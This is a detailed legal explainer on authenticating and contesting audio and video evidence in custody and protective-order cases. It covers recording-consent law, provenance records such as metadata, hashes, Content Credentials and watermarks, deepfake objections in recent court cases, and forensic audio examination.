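A voicemail should raise no consent problem, since the caller knows that the phone is recording. The law on secretly recording a live call or conversation varies by state. Federal law allows it if one party to the conversation consents, and that party can be the person recording. An older count in the Digital Media Law Project's *Recording Phone Calls, Conversations, Meetings and Hearings* lists 38 states and the District of Columbia as having similar one-party rules. A parent who hides a phone in a child's schoolbag to record the other parent's home is not a party to those conversations, so a one-party rule may not protect that parent.

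Other states require consent from everyone in the conversation. In California it is a crime to record a confidential conversation without that consent, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *State Law*, and the same statute generally bars the recording as evidence. Some states are hard to classify. Delaware, for example, has two conflicting statutes, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Telephone and electronic communications* advises following the stricter one.

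California makes an exception for domestic violence victims who are seeking a restraining order. Under section 633.6, in FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* (2026), a victim may record a confidential communication from the abuser if the victim reasonably believes it may contain evidence relevant to the order. The victim may use the recording only to give that evidence to the court, so sending it to relatives or posting it online would fall outside the exception. A judge who grants the order can also allow the victim to record any later contact that the order forbids.

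In England and Wales, no rule automatically excludes improperly obtained evidence, according to *Covert recordings in Family Law proceedings concerning children* (2025), guidance from the Family Justice Council, an advisory body. A parent who wants to use a secret recording should apply early, on Form C2, and state what the recording is, whether anyone has edited it, why the parent made it secretly and how it bears on the case. The judge should first ask whether the contents would matter if they were genuine, and only then spend time and money on authenticity.

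The guidance is stricter than Rule 901(a) on one point. If a party cannot establish that a recording is authentic, the court should not admit it as proof of what it contains. An American judge could admit the same recording because a reasonable person might believe it is authentic. The English court can still consider that a parent made the recording, and this often counts against the parent. The guidance warns that repeated secret recording can amount to harassment or controlling behaviour, and that recording children rarely serves their welfare. In a 2016 case, a father had secretly recorded his daughter. The judge found nothing useful in the recordings and ordered the father to pay £1,500 for transcripts and £9,240 towards the mother's costs.

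Secret recordings sometimes reveal the truth. In a 2015 case described in the guidance, a mother with a learning disability had recorded her baby's foster carer being racist and hostile towards her. The recordings emerged only at the final hearing, but they destroyed the credibility of the carer's allegations against the mother.

### What a party should do, in order

For a parent in A's position, the order of the steps matters because some of the evidence can disappear.

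1. Keep the device. A should not trade in the phone, reset it or delete the message, and should check whether the voicemail service deletes old messages automatically. If B raises a genuine question about the recording, the judge may want the original, and an examiner certainly will.

2. Export the original. A should save the message with the phone's own export function, not by playing it aloud to another device, and leave that file untouched. Any trimming or conversion should happen on a separate copy. The Family Justice Council's *Litigants guide to covert recordings* (2025) similarly tells people to have an unedited version ready for the court and the other parties.

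3. Write down the circumstances the same day. A's note should include the date and time, the number on the screen, what had happened that evening and who else has heard the message. Months later, A will have to testify to these details and B's lawyer will test them.

4. Look for corroboration that A does not control. The phone company's call record is the obvious place to start, and A should request it early in case the company does not keep it for long. A friend who was in the room when A first played the message can confirm when it arrived, though not who spoke. B's own later messages may do more than either, because B would have to explain them.

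## Proving where a recording came from

A's testimony may get the voicemail admitted, but B can still argue that the voice is a clone. To answer that, A needs provenance, a record of what device or program made the file, when, and what anyone has changed since. A would want to show that B's phone called A's on Tuesday night, that the voicemail system stored the sound of that call, and that the file in court contains the same sound. No single record covers all of this, so A has to combine several.

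### Metadata

A phone photo usually contains the time, the phone model and, unless the owner has turned off location tagging, the coordinates where it was taken. An audio file tends to contain less, often only a creation time and the name of the encoding software. The most useful details about a voicemail are in the phone's voicemail list rather than in the sound file. The list gives a number, date and length for each message. An exported copy may lack some of these details, which is another reason for A to keep the phone.

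Forwarding a recording can erase more of its history, because many messaging apps compress photos and videos before sending them and drop the original time and location. If A plays the voicemail aloud and records it on a second phone, the new file's creation date is the day A made the copy. Even moving a file to a laptop can give it a new date. A parent who lost a phone and downloaded an old video from a family chat may therefore have a genuine recording with almost nothing in the file to show where it came from.

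A court might hold missing or inconsistent file data against the parent who offers a recording. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a list of facts that could support a claim of AI fabrication, which Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the federal evidence rules committee, has proposed for the note to draft Rule 901(c). The list includes missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps and the absence of the native file, meaning the file as the device first saved it. Brinsa notes that at most two of the eight items concern what a person can see or hear. Ordinary forwarding can produce several of the others, so a judge should ask how the file reached the court before drawing conclusions from them.

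Metadata is easy to fake. Free programs can change a file's dates and locations, and anyone can set a phone's clock back before recording. A plausible date is some evidence that a recording was not carelessly forged, but it helps rule out a careful forgery only if it matches a record the forger could not edit.

### Hashes and chain of custody

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program calculates from every bit of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing a single bit produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If A's lawyer hashes the exported voicemail in March and the court's copy has the same hash in June, the two files are identical.

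A match shows only that the file has not changed since the first hash. If A cloned B's voice on Tuesday and hashed the file on Wednesday, the two strings would still match in June. A mismatch does not necessarily mean that someone tampered with the recording, because converting the voicemail to another audio format changes the hash even if the recording sounds the same. A should hash the export early, before any conversion, and email the string to someone who will keep a dated copy, such as a lawyer.

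The chain of custody is the record of who has held the phone and the file, and what each person did with them. Police document it with sealed bags and signed forms. In a family case the chain usually starts with one of the parties, who may have been the only person with access to the phone for weeks. A careful chain can rebut a claim that A's lawyer or an examiner tampered with the file, but it cannot cover the period before A gave the file to anyone else, so A needs a record of that period that someone else kept.

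### Certificates in place of witnesses

Two paragraphs added to Federal Rule 902 in 2017 let a party prove some of these technical points with a certificate signed by a qualified person instead of testimony. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system that produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file, if a process of digital identification, in practice usually a hash comparison, confirms the copy. Under both, the proponent must give the other side reasonable written notice before the hearing and let them inspect the record and the certificate.

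An employee of B's phone company could certify the call log under Rule 902(13), and an examiner who copied A's phone could certify the copy under Rule 902(14). Each certificate proves only what its signer could have proved by testifying. An exact copy of A's phone includes any fake that was already on it. The opponent can still object on other grounds, such as hearsay, according to the drafting committee's note to the 2017 change.

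A family court needs a state equivalent, and not every state has copied both paragraphs. California has another route in sections 1560 to 1562 of its Evidence Code, which let a company answer a subpoena for business records by sending copies with a custodian's sworn statement. Either method takes time, so it suits a custody trial better than a Washington protective order hearing, where the looser rules may let B rely on a call log downloaded from an online account.

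### Phone, cloud and messaging records

A phone company's call log usually shows the two numbers, the start time and the length of the call. The length is an underrated check on a voicemail. If the recipient's greeting runs for 15 seconds and the message for 40, the call should have lasted about 55 seconds, and no one could have left that message in a six-second call.

Records from B's phone company are better evidence than records from A's, because a call disguised to show B's number may appear in A's records but should not appear among the calls made from B's line. A normally needs B's cooperation or a subpoena to see B's records. A subpoena will rarely get A the messages themselves, because courts generally read the federal Stored Communications Act as barring phone, email and messaging companies from giving message contents to a civil litigant. A company may release them if the sender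 or recipient consents, so A can ask for A's own voicemail if the company still has it.

Services with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp and Signal, cannot read the messages they carry, so the best sources are the phones at each end and their backups. In TechRadar's *In an era of deepfakes, can digital evidence still be trusted?* (2026), Ryan Shields, a digital forensics specialist at the consultancy S-RM, describes two screenshots of the same WhatsApp conversation. Both show the same participants and realistic timestamps, but one confirms an agreement and the other gives different terms. Shields writes that without the message database, the device or a backup, it can be difficult to tell whether a screenshot is accurate. A family case normally involves two phones, one on each side, and a forger would have to alter both to make a fake message appear on each.

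If a video reached a cloud storage company's server at 9.20 on Tuesday night, it was made before then. The upload time does not show how much earlier it was made, or whether the events in it happened.

### Co-parenting apps

Courts often order separated parents to communicate through an app such as OurFamilyWizard or TalkingParents. The company stores the messages, users cannot edit or delete what they have sent, and the log shows when each message was sent and when the other parent first opened it. Either parent can order a certified copy. The California wife's trick of relabelling a contact would fail here because both parents have the same log. TalkingParents can also record calls made through the app, so a company with no stake in the case holds the audio.

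These logs tie a message to an account, but a new partner with the password could have typed it. For an attachment, they show only when it was uploaded and from which account, so a cloned recording would be timestamped just as a real one would. A parent who knows the app keeps everything may make threats elsewhere, as B allegedly did in a voicemail.

### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials are signed data attached to a media file, intended to record its provenance from the moment it is made. They follow the technical standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) list Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among the participating companies, and note that C2PA is an industry effort, not a government or international standard.

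A camera that supports the standard holds a secret signing key. When someone takes a photo, the camera hashes the image, adds statements about how and when it made the file, and signs the bundle, which the standard calls a manifest. According to implementation guidance from C2PA, a standard manifest must record whether a program created the file or opened an existing one for editing. The standard includes a code for video made by a generative AI model. If someone later crops the photo in a program that supports the standard, the program adds its own signed entry. C2PA also provides a marker for AI use at each step, so the history can distinguish a human-made original from a later AI edit. That distinction would help a parent who used an AI tool to remove kitchen noise from a genuine video.

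A validation program hashes the image again and compares the result with the signed hash. It then checks the signature and whether the signer's certificate traces back to an issuer on C2PA's trust list, much as a web browser checks a site's certificate. That list has changed recently. IPTC (2025), a technical standards body for the news industry, presented a plan to freeze the interim list on 1 January 2026 and replace it with an official one, with older certificates working until they expired. The result can therefore depend on when someone runs the check and which program they use.

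### Who supports them in late 2026

The current version of the standard is 2.4, from April 2026. C2PA (2026) reported in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had working applications. Google's Pixel 10 was an early leader among phones. Lynch and Hanna (2025), writing for Google, said that its camera app attaches credentials to every photo. Samsung follows the same standard, according to Android Authority. TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* reported in May 2026 that Google planned to extend the credentials to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10.

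Apple built its own system, an optional photo mode called Reference Image on the iPhone 18 Pro, which was announced in September 2026. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) explains it in detail. The image sensor signs the raw data and the earliest time the photo could have been taken before the data leaves the hardware, and the phone adds a latest possible time shortly afterwards. The owner can then send this "digital negative" to Apple's servers, which check it, turn it into a viewable picture and sign the result. The phone then deletes the negative after 30 days unless the owner saves it, so a parent who may need it in court should save it.

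In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to support Content Credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Individual photographers can now buy a licence for Sony's version, Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. As of December 2026, Sony's version works for still images but not video, according to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*.

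Credentials are also common on the output of AI services. OpenAI has attached them to generated images since 2024. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* describes an automatic rollout across the company's applications during August 2026. Resemble AI, which makes synthetic voices, became an approved issuer in May, according to its *C2PA content credentials in watermark detection* (2026).

This coverage fits family disputes badly because the phones and cameras mostly sign still photos, while the recordings parents bring to court are more often audio or video. Owners must also select Apple's mode beforehand, and few people change camera settings when an argument turns violent.

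### Watermarks

A watermark is a faint pattern that an AI service builds into the pixels or sound. Google's SynthID, the most widely shared system, leaves a pattern that people do not notice but a matching program can find. By May 2026, Google had put it on more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, according to Tarre (2026) in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*. Google's partners on such tools include Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). ElevenLabs sells voice cloning, so its adoption of SynthID could matter to cases like B's.

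According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the signed metadata in Content Credentials holds more detail than a watermark but can disappear when someone uploads, resizes or screenshots a file. A watermark can survive some of those changes. OpenAI added SynthID watermarks to images in May 2026 and to supported audio at the end of July.

A watermark can help show that a recording is fake, but a recording without one may still be fake. The forger may have used a service that adds no watermark, and EBU, the European broadcasters' union, notes that people have built tools that they say remove SynthID watermarks. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the federal rules committee in October 2026 that each company runs its own watermarking system and that nobody has a universal way to verify content.

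### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the file and that the protected parts have not changed since. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that verification cannot reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that a scene is true. A parent could play a deepfake of the other parent on a large monitor and film it with a phone that signs its videos. The new file would have a valid signature because the phone did record what was on the monitor. So would a video of actors staging an argument.

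Manufacturers know that a forger can film a screen. Sony says its 3D check can tell a real subject from a flat image on a display. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its private fraud analysis looks for photos of screens, and InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same problem. A forger can also change the claims about an image without altering the image itself. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes attacks that replace a manifest with one that contains different claims.

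Golaszewski and colleagues found more basic faults in C2PA versions 2.2 to 2.4. A photographer, Adam Horshack, got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one checking program still reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. The researchers also replaced the timestamp on an image, and a checker did not detect the change. An image from an Arizona government trial passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file, and a custody dispute can easily last longer than a year.

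They conclude that courts should not yet rely on C2PA for legal evidence. That seems right if relying on it means treating a green tick as conclusive. But a signature that passes a revocation check and matches a call log or a witness's account is still better than no signature, and a party should be able to offer it alongside other evidence.

### What a missing credential means

Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, and many devices never add them. How much a missing credential affects a judge's view depends on how many genuine recordings have one. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of genuine recordings reach court with a valid credential and no fakes do. A missing credential then multiplies the odds that a recording is genuine by 0.98, because 98% of genuine recordings and all fakes lack one. A judge who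 initially thought the recording was 50% likely to be genuine would move to about 49.5%. If 90% of genuine recordings had credentials and fakes still had none, a missing credential would multiply the odds by 0.1, and the judge would move from 50% to about 9%.

The relevant percentage is the one for the specific device and the route the file took. If a parent says a photo came straight from a Pixel 10's own camera app, a missing credential is odd, and the other side can fairly ask why. The other side has no such reason to ask about a photo that went through a chat app, or about any voicemail.

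### Location data and people in hiding

A parent who has fled an abuser may have to give the abuser a copy of every exhibit. An original photo or video may contain coordinates that reveal the new address. The parent can turn off the camera's location setting before recording. For an existing file, the safer course is to keep the original untouched, remove the location from the other side's copy, and tell the judge about the removal. The judge could then let an examiner see the original under an order not to disclose the address. If the judge is not told, the missing metadata could look like one of the signs of fabrication on Capra's list.

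C2PA, the standard behind Content Credentials, lets a device leave some data outside the signed part of a file so that users can remove it later. Golaszewski and colleagues found that a Pixel 10 Pro put its GPS data there, and that they could insert a false location without a checking program flagging it. An abuser could do the same to make it seem that the other parent had been somewhere they had never been.

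Names can also leak. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a scenario from a report by the human rights group WITNESS, in which a filmmaker enters a name, email address and country while setting up software that supports C2PA. WITNESS warns that such details could expose the maker of an anonymous recording. Good design can reduce the risk. Lynch and Hanna say that nobody can link Pixel photos to each other or to the person who took them, and Gregory reports that Apple's mode does not rely on location.

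### The voicemail

A's voicemail has no Content Credentials because ordinary phone calls don't use them. The closest equivalent is STIR/SHAKEN, a scheme under which American phone companies sign the caller's number on many calls. Some phones then mark the call as verified in the call log. That mark would support A's claim about the number, but not about the voice.

B can check the 40-second message for a SynthID watermark with the tool described in OpenAI's *Content provenance*, which accepts audio of up to 60 seconds. A positive result would be strong evidence that AI made or processed the sound. A negative result would do little harm to B's case, because the tool does not detect audio from other companies' models, and compression, which phone systems use heavily, can weaken the watermark. OpenAI also warns against using the result to infer who made a file, so even a positive result would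 not show that A was responsible.

The call log matters more. If B's phone company recorded a 55-second call to A's number at 9.14 on Tuesday night, B has to explain it. Someone else may have had B's phone, or B may have left a harmless message that A replaced. The phone company's stored copy, if it still exists, would show whether A replaced the message. If the log shows no call, A's account is much weaker unless B used another line.

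### A presumption for signed media

Lawmakers could give signed media a presumption of authenticity, so that a court would accept a validly signed recording as genuine unless the opponent produced evidence against it. In family court, this would spare a parent with a signed video of a violent handover the cost of hiring an expert every time the other parent claimed it was AI-generated. It would also give people a reason to use devices that sign their recordings.

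The presumption would change little at the admission stage, because the sufficiency standard already lets a witness with knowledge authenticate a recording. It would matter more in deciding how much weight the recording gets, or in a court that adopted something like draft Rule 901(c) and required more than a witness's testimony. It would then favour whoever had the signed file, whether an honest parent or a forger who had filmed a screen.

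It could also harm people whose recordings have no signature. A judge who regularly hears that signed recordings are presumed genuine may start to doubt unsigned ones, even if the law forbids that inference. Unsigned recordings would include every voicemail, most audio and anything from an older phone, and a parent who fled with a cheap replacement phone could be among the first to lose out. Brinsa makes a related argument, that courts will come to rely on a file's history and that this history usually belongs to a company.

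A narrower presumption would avoid some of these problems. After a check for revoked certificates, the court could presume only that a particular device made the file at about the stated time, and rely on ordinary evidence to decide what the recording shows. The rule could also bar any inference from a missing signature unless the device signs by default and the file came straight from it. Even this narrower rule seems premature while two approved checking programs can disagree about the same photo.

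## Objecting that a recording is fake

Parent B has heard the voicemail and says the voice is a clone. B can argue that the judge should exclude the voicemail or, if it is admitted, should not believe it. The first argument is much harder to win.

A's recognition of the voice would meet the sufficiency standard even if B's expert reported that the voice was synthetic, because a reasonable person might believe A over the expert. Daniel Capra criticizes this result in a memo for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), arguing that even a well-supported deepfake objection has little effect on admission because the proponent has already met the only standard that applies. Draft Rule 901(c) would raise that standard once the opponent offered enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the recording was fabricated.

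*Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 federal case in Virginia, resembles B's. In a dispute over a settlement, the defendant said that a recording of a phone call was a deepfake. After a hearing, the judge found the recording authentic because a witness who knew the defendant's voice had identified it. The judge in *United States v. Khalilian*, the prosecution over recorded threats, also thought a witness who knew the speaker's voice would probably be enough. Capra objects that a voice clone can fool such a witness. He is right about the risk, but for now A's sister will probably get the voicemail admitted.

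Canadian law gives the proponent similar help. Mach reports that the Canada Evidence Act and many provincial statutes presume an electronic record is authentic if the system that stored it was working properly. Kelly Friedman, a litigator who specialises in electronic evidence, told her that many deepfakes could easily meet that standard.

### What courts do with a bare assertion

In *State v. Amyda*, a woman in Iowa received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. Brown (2026) explains in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that she recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and the distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that made the video and could not establish the file's history. The defence argued that nobody who had seen the events or made the recording could vouch for it, and that the court should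 not accept a copy when AI can produce convincing fakes. The trial judge admitted the video, and a jury convicted Max Amyda.

The Iowa Supreme Court unanimously upheld the conviction on 9 October 2026, according to On Brief, a blog about Iowa appeals. Justice Edward Mansfield, who wrote the opinion, is also a liaison to the federal committee working on draft Rule 901(c). The court held that the woman's detailed identification was enough to authenticate the video, even though she had been asleep during the events. The second argument concerned Iowa's rule on copies, which has the same "genuine question" test as federal Rule 1003. Amyda's lawyer had pointed to well-known deepfakes but to nothing suspicious about this video, and the court held that such speculation did not raise a genuine question.

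The result seems right, because a forger would have needed to know what her room and his hand looked like, and Amyda offered no evidence that such a person existed. But the Iowa Court of Appeals had treated the deepfake claim as a matter of weight, and losing the objection did not stop him from telling the jury, without evidence, that the video was fake.

A specific complaint gets more attention than a general one. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man who had sued a casino after a scuffle with its security staff said that someone had added speech he never uttered to the footage. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the surveillance video. The police swore that they could not add material to their footage, and the casino supplied a forensic analyst's report that its files were authentic. The judge watched the footage and found no sign of alteration, and the man had no expert of his own. He also faced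 a higher standard than someone who only objects to a recording, because he was asking the court to sanction the other side for tampering with evidence.

In *United States v. Martinez*, a California defendant asked to inspect the original wiretap equipment to show that recordings were fabricated. The judge refused but left him free to make the argument to the jury. This was a poor compromise, because the defendant could not examine the equipment for evidence and the jury might still hear the accusation without any.

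In cases collected by Mitchell, other judges have reacted in opposite ways to unsupported claims. In *Huang v. Tesla*, the company would not confirm that a video of Elon Musk was genuine, saying he was famous enough to be a target for deepfakes. The judge criticised the refusal, fearing that any famous person could use the same excuse to disown their words. But in Guy Reffitt's trial over the January 6 riot, the judge let a defence lawyer ask an FBI agent whether AI had manipulated a video, although the lawyer could offer no basis for the idea. In Kyle Rittenhouse's trial, the defence objected that zooming in on a video on an iPad might alter it. The judge required the prosecution to prove otherwise through an expert, and it had none ready.

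Courts can act when a party suggests without any basis that evidence is fake. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeal court upheld a trial judge's decision to bar a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message. The defence had not connected the demonstration to any message in the case, so it could only have made jurors doubt screenshots in general. The judge had relied on Rule 403, which allows a court to exclude evidence if the risk of confusion or unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal judge in New York overturned a judgment for the defence because its lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

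### What carries over to family court

*Amyda*, *Khalilian*, *Martinez* and *Peterson* are criminal cases, and the protections in *Peterson* and *Lee* exist mainly for juries. A family judge who finds a general lecture on deepfakes unhelpful can ignore it or cut it short to save hearing time.

The more important difference is who makes the claim. Amyda's lawyer suggested that the video might be fake, and a lawyer's suggestion is not evidence. In a family case, B will usually testify. If B swears "I did not leave that message," a judge should not treat the statement as the kind of speculation that failed in Iowa, because B would know. B also has less freedom to stay silent than a criminal defendant, because a judge in a civil case can often draw an adverse inference from a party's refusal to testify.

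The leading family law ruling so far reached the opposite result from *Amyda*. In *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)*, a child protection case, Chief Judge Wilson (2026) wrote for a 4–3 majority of New York's highest court. Erie County accused a mother of failing to protect her 14-year-old daughter from the mother's live-in boyfriend. The only evidence of abuse was three videos, which the FBI had found on the computer of a stranger who said he had hacked into a home security camera. An investigator testified that the room matched the family's living room, and the mother had identified her boyfriend and daughter in still images. The daughter denied any abuse in an interview. The Family Court admitted the videos and made findings of abuse.

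The majority reversed and dismissed the petitions. It relied on a 1999 precedent, *People v. Patterson*, in which the court had found similar evidence inadequate to authenticate a grocery store's security tape. Wilson wrote that matching the furniture had become an even weaker check, because forgers usually start with real footage of real places. He concluded that the county had to show the videos were reliable and had made little effort to do so, though he did not find that anyone had altered them. The county made no recorded attempt to get a sworn statement from the man who had saved the clips, and nobody asked the FBI agent whether he had examined the files for tampering.

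The dissenters said that nobody had used the word "deepfake" in the Family Court. Counsel there had complained about the gap of more than two years before the FBI recovered the videos, and said that someone might have altered them. Judge Singas listed the details a forger would have needed to get right, including objects that police later found in a locked bedroom with no camera. She also argued that the technology of the time could not have produced such videos. Wilson replied that face-swapping tools had been available since 2017 and that the likelihood of alteration was irrelevant. The dissenters seem right that fabrication was very unlikely, but Wilson fairly answers that a county taking children from their mother should ask its own witness the obvious questions.

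The case was hard on the children whichever side was right. The son was still in foster care when the court ruled, four years after the county filed. If the videos were genuine, a girl was abused and the case ended without a finding that she was. In August 2024, while the mother was still seeking an appeal, the Family Court had ordered the videos destroyed, so an examiner may never be able to determine whether they were genuine.

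A New York parent in B's position would rely on Wilson's opinion to argue that A must prove the voicemail reliable even if B has little evidence against it. A is still in a better position than Erie County was, because A received the message, kept the phone and can testify about both.

### What federal judges say they would require

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules wanted to know how often judges face these objections, so in January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal trial-level judges. Its memo, printed in the committee's May 2026 papers, reports 931 responses, a rate of 45%. Of the 15 judges who had faced a deepfake challenge, in 2024 and 2025 ten had seen one, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28 challenges.

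The researchers asked whether the judges had required the challenger to make an initial showing before they looked further into the challenge. Eight had and nine had not. Two of these 17 judges had skipped the first question, so Esquire Deposition Solutions is wrong to attribute all 17 answers to the 15 judges. Of the 905 judges who answered but had never handled a challenge, 745 (82%) said they would require an initial showing.

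Of those 745, 679 described what they would want:

| Lowest showing the judge would accept | Judges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit or technical evidence | 283 | 42% |
| A reasoned argument for suspecting a deepfake | 240 | 35% |
| Depends on the case | 41 | 6% |
| Not sure | 36 | 5% |
| More information from the proponent instead | 26 | 4% |
| Expert evidence | 22 | 3% |
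| Sworn testimony | 17 | 3% |
| Other | 14 | 2% |

These answers are more favorable to B than the 82% suggests. About three-quarters of the judges would look further if given an affidavit, some technical evidence or a good argument, and very few would insist on an expert. Two of the eight judges who had required a showing demanded expert evidence, but eight is too few to support a firm conclusion. The survey also covers federal judges, most of whom were describing what they would do in a case they have never had. A state judge with a full list of protective order hearings may be less willing to look further.

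Some disputes never reach a ruling. One judge told the researchers about an informant who gave the government false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors dropped the case without explanation, and the reason became known only when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice.

### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake when people know that fakes exist. The claim works even if it is not very convincing, as long as it makes a listener who has heard of deepfakes less sure that the evidence is real.

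*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes five survey experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults saw reports of real political scandals, in some cases followed by the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support for the politician when people read about the scandal, but did little when they saw video of it. That is encouraging for anyone with a genuine recording, but the experiments took place before convincing fakes became cheap to make, and people may trust video less now.

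Warnings can have a similar effect. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) found that telling people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve real videos, but no better at spotting fakes. Courts that train judges to watch for AI evidence should take this seriously, because a judge who learns only that fakes are everywhere may be easier to persuade that a real recording is fake. Both studies tested members of the public on political material. Judges hear both sides and have to give reasons, which may protect them somewhat, but in Nelson's account, the family court dismissed genuine iPad photos as fakes without any evidence.

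Some scholars think people are right to lose trust in recordings. Ed Cheng, a law professor whose essay Capra discusses, argues that if anyone can make a passable fake, people will adjust, and a recording will be about as credible as the witness who presents it. That may work in a commercial dispute with several witnesses and years of email. But in a home with two adults and no other witness, A's recording would be no more credible than A's word, which is all A had without it.

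### Where to set the threshold in abuse cases

If B can force an inquiry just by calling a recording a deepfake, an abuser can challenge every genuine recording with almost no effort or expense. A, who may have fled with little money, would then have to find an expert or wait through postponements. If A gives up on the recording, B has succeeded without proving anything. Judge Singas predicted in *Matter of M.S.* that litigants of every kind would now raise baseless deepfake defences, and abusers have more reason than most to do so.

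But if B is innocent, B cannot describe how the fake was made, because B was not there. A has the evidence that would expose it, such as the original message and the phone it arrived on. A court that demands evidence of fabrication before it allows any inquiry may therefore be demanding evidence that only the inquiry could produce. Erica Yew, the California judge, worries that deepfakes could in practice force defendants to prove a negative, even though no one decided that they should.

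No single threshold solves both problems, but how much B must show could depend on what B asks for. Comparing the voicemail entry on A's phone with a call log takes minutes, so B's detailed sworn denial ought to be enough to get that. B should have to point to something specific about this recording to get an expert examination that delays the hearing by months or that A has to pay for. A's phone may hold a new address or messages to a lawyer, so even for the quick check, B should see only the entry for that one call and should not get the phone.

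### B's grounds, from strongest to weakest

B's best ground for objecting to a voicemail is a mismatch with the call records from B's phone company, unless B had access to another phone. B can request these records without A's cooperation and should do so the day A's papers arrive.

An alibi can be the strongest ground for objecting to a video. One judge in the federal survey gave the example of a picture of a man in a place he had never been. An alibi does much less against a voicemail, because people can phone from almost anywhere. Friends who had dinner with B cannot rule out that B stepped outside for a minute to make the call. B would need something that made the call close to impossible, such as surgery or a flight without phone service, preferably with a record from the hospital or airline.

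The value of an expert's opinion depends on what the expert examined. An examiner who has compared the exported file with the message on A's phone can say much more than one who ran a 40-second clip through detection software. B also has to submit the report on time. In *Freedman Normand Friedland v. Cyrulnik*, one of the cases the survey researchers traced, the court never decided whether a video was AI-made because the expert's report was late.

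B may also notice something odd in the sound, such as a phrase B never uses, a missing breath or background noise that stops abruptly. B should point to the exact second and bring genuine recordings to compare, ideally voicemails left on the same phone in the same month. The judge in *Mendones*, the California case with the deepfake witness, compared the suspect videos with a genuine one of the same person and found differences in accent, pauses and choice of words. An oddity alone is weak evidence, however, because phone networks distort voices and people sound strange when they are furious. In the casino case, the jolt the plaintiff pointed to did not help him once an analyst had vouched for the file.

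A sworn denial is the weakest ground because a guilty person would swear the same thing. B can strengthen it with details that someone can check, such as where B was at 9.14, who else had B's phone and when B last called A. B should also say what is false, because a wholly synthetic voice and an altered real message call for different checks. The father in the British case denied only the threats, so his lawyers knew to look for edits. A client's firm denial is a good reason to contest the voicemail, but it gives the lawyer no basis for telling the judge that AI made it.

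## What forensic examiners and detection software can establish

B pays an audio examiner for an expert opinion on the voicemail. The examiner can inspect the file for signs of editing, compare the voice with recordings known to be of B, and run software that estimates whether AI generated the speech. These methods test different things, so a voicemail can pass one test and fail another.

### What the file can reveal

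*Best Practices for Digital Audio Authentication*, from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes guidance for forensic laboratories, describes the usual American method. The examiner tests whether a recording is consistent with how it was supposedly made. This requires the original file, the recording device if possible, and an account of when and where the recording was made. SWGDE warns against relying on any single test. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes has a similar manual for European laboratories, according to Fraunhofer IDMT's *European forensic experts have published for the first time a practical guide*.

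File structure is the easiest place to start. A phone saves sound and its accompanying data in a regular layout, and editing programs often reorder, add or delete some of that data. The examiner makes test recordings on the same phone, or the same model, and compares the layouts. For A's voicemail, the examiner would leave a few test messages in A's mailbox and export them the same way. A mismatch is good evidence that another program has saved the file, but it doesn't show that anyone changed the words, because converting a file to another format also causes a mismatch. If A hands over only a converted copy, the examiner can't analyse the original format.

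A file's compression history can also contain evidence of editing. Phones and messaging apps shrink sound files by discarding detail that people are unlikely to hear. Someone who edits such a file normally has to decompress it, make the change and compress it again, and the second compression leaves statistical traces. Forwarding an unedited file through a chat app can leave the same traces. A voicemail also goes through the phone network's compression before the mailbox applies its own, so "double compression" in A's voicemail is evidence of editing only if the test messages lack it.

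Cuts and insertions can also show up in the sound. The examiner listens repeatedly for changes in the background noise, then studies the waveform and a spectrogram, which shows the frequencies present at each moment. A stretch of digital silence, or background noise that changes abruptly between two words, can mark a join. So can a jump in the DC offset, a small constant voltage that a recorder's circuits add to everything it records. These methods suit an edited recording like the British phone call but are much less useful for a wholly synthetic message, which has no joins. Loud noise can hide a join, and a voice too loud for the microphone distorts the offset measurement.

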